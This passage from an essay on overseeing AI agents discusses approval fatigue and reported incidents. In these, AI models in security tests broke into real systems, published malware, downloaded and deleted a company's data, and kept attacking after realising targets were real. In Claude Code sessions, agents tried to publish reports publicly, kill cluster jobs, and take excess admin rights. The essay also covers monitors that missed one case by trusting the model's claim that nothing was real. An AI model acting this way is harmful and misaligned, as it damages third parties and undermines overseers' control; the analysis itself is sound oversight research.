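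### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. The difference suggests that people think harder about a few large proposals than about many small ones. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, however, since most requests are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan over taste.

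To test how much attention people pay to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automatic check stopped 89 percent.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
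|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110. The testers also got worse, stopping about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. Still, the commands they approved were obviously dangerous, so the testers failed through inattention rather than poor foresight. An overseer who misses a plainly destructive command won't do better at predicting subtle effects a month away, even if those effects are predictable. Willison, a software developer who comments on AI tools, agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automatic check still missed 11 percent.

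Experienced users seem less inclined to approve every step. In the February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to active monitoring, in which users correct the agent as it works instead of predicting what each action will do. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often.

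### Break-ins during security tests

The best-documented failures of foresight happened in tests that unexpectedly reached real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each test gave the model a fictional target and asked it to retrieve hidden information from the target's machine. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the testers believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. TechSpot reported that the mistake resulted from a misunderstanding.

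Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so nobody needed a long forecast. Anyone who knew about the internet connection could have foreseen the general danger before the first action, because the task was to break into a machine and the prompt set no limits on where to look. The testers wrongly believed that there was no connection, which was a basic mistake about the test's setup rather than a tiny error of the kind that grows in a chaotic system. Better forecasting from that starting point would not have helped, because even a thousand simulated runs with the internet switched off would have shown none of this harm.

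One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target in its exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records. The testers also didn't know that this company existed, though they could have found it with a search on the day they wrote the exercise.

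Even if they had known about the connection, they would not have known how the models would behave. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's first review had found six such runs among the 141,006 in which, by its July account, a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. An overseer who knew only the overall rate would have thought the behaviour extremely rare, but it was the normal result in one unusual kind of situation. This fits Bellot and colleagues' theorems about agents in unfamiliar settings. However, the 80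 percent figure comes from a simulation that Anthropic designed with the incidents in mind, and models may behave differently on real systems.

An internal research model broke into outside accounts, worked out that they were real, and stopped. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the record and found that it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The best forecast at such a point would have been that the attack would probably continue, and that forecast would have scored badly on the original run. Without the reruns, an overseer might have concluded from the outcome that the model was reliably cautious.

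Even afterwards, the incidents took time to understand, although everyone involved had complete logs from the start. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had referred to the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish their task.

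These cases also test the idea that overseers should read an agent's reasons. Anthropic checked afterwards which of its monitors would have flagged the incidents. Its new monitors that read the model's reasoning caught all but the Mythos 5 incident, which they would have missed because they relied on the model's premise that nothing was real. Filters for dangerous cyber activity would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. Judging the agent's steps would have worked here without forecasting their consequences, but overseers who relied on the agent's own account of the facts would sometimes have repeated the testers' original mistake.

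A separate incident shows that knowing an agent has internet access isn't always enough to predict what it will do. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so anything its testers failed to foresee must have concerned the agent's choices or the limits placed on them.

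### Near misses in ordinary software work

Security tests are unusual because the agent has instructions to attack something. Anthropic also describes three harmful actions that its automatic check stopped during its own staff's everyday use of Claude Code:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
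- Someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

In the first two cases, the harm would have followed within moments. The overseer needed to know two facts about the present, whether the site was public and whether the jobs were still running. The onion contract in Anthropic's office shop was similar.

The third case is more interesting for long-range oversight because an excessive permission may sit unused for a year before someone misuses it. When the role was requested, nobody could say when that would happen or how much harm it would do. But the overseer had enough reason to refuse the role without predicting either, because it gave more access than the request called for.

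The automatic check also improved through better knowledge of the present, without any attempt to simulate the future. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, supplied artificial attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12 to 7 percent across those Anthropic had seen and a set it had not. The three near misses are successes that the vendor picked, so they can't show what the check let through.

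Anthropic also looked for harm that got through in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. A model graded the sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the users. Because the model graded recorded sessions, it would mostly have missed damage that surfaced weeks later.

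### Why the record favours quick harms

Of these cases, the fourth break-in comes closest to a late discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Its first search had missed the relevant set of records, which staff found while assembling material for METR. Although the discovery was late, the harm did not develop slowly, because the break-in happened during the run.

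Well-documented examples of slow harm from an agent's action are hard to find, and they would be even if such harm were common. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million records. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged. The search found no further cases as severe. This kind of search can find a break-in because traces of it remain in the agent's own log. If the lamp firm's agent haggles so rudely that a supplier stops offering it the best glass, the log will contain some emails and a completed order, but not the supplier's decision.

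Suppose agents cause equal numbers of quick and slow harms, and people notice and trace 80 percent of the quick ones but only 5 percent of the slow ones. The incident record would then contain 16 quick harms for every slow one. A reader might conclude from it that overseers need to look only a day ahead, even though half of the harms came later.

Agents are new, which adds to the bias. If the total number of actions they have taken doubles every six months, three quarters of those actions happened in the last year. Harm that takes a year to appear could so far have appeared for only the other quarter, even with perfect detection.

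Programmers may already be overlooking some failures that take time to appear. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, argues that when people report agents building complex software for days without help, the code is often broken and they haven't noticed. He recommends mutation testing, in which a programmer plants faults in the code to see whether the existing tests catch them. This is one software trainer's experience, not a survey, but it suggests a way to look for delayed harm before it occurs, at least in software, where someone can rerun the tests.

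Harm is even harder to attribute when it results from many agents' combined actions. If thousands of firms' purchasing agents all switch glass suppliers at the first late delivery, glassmakers may stop offering long contracts, and prices may rise for everyone. No single approval would have caused this, so each overseer could review every action their agent took and find nothing to report.
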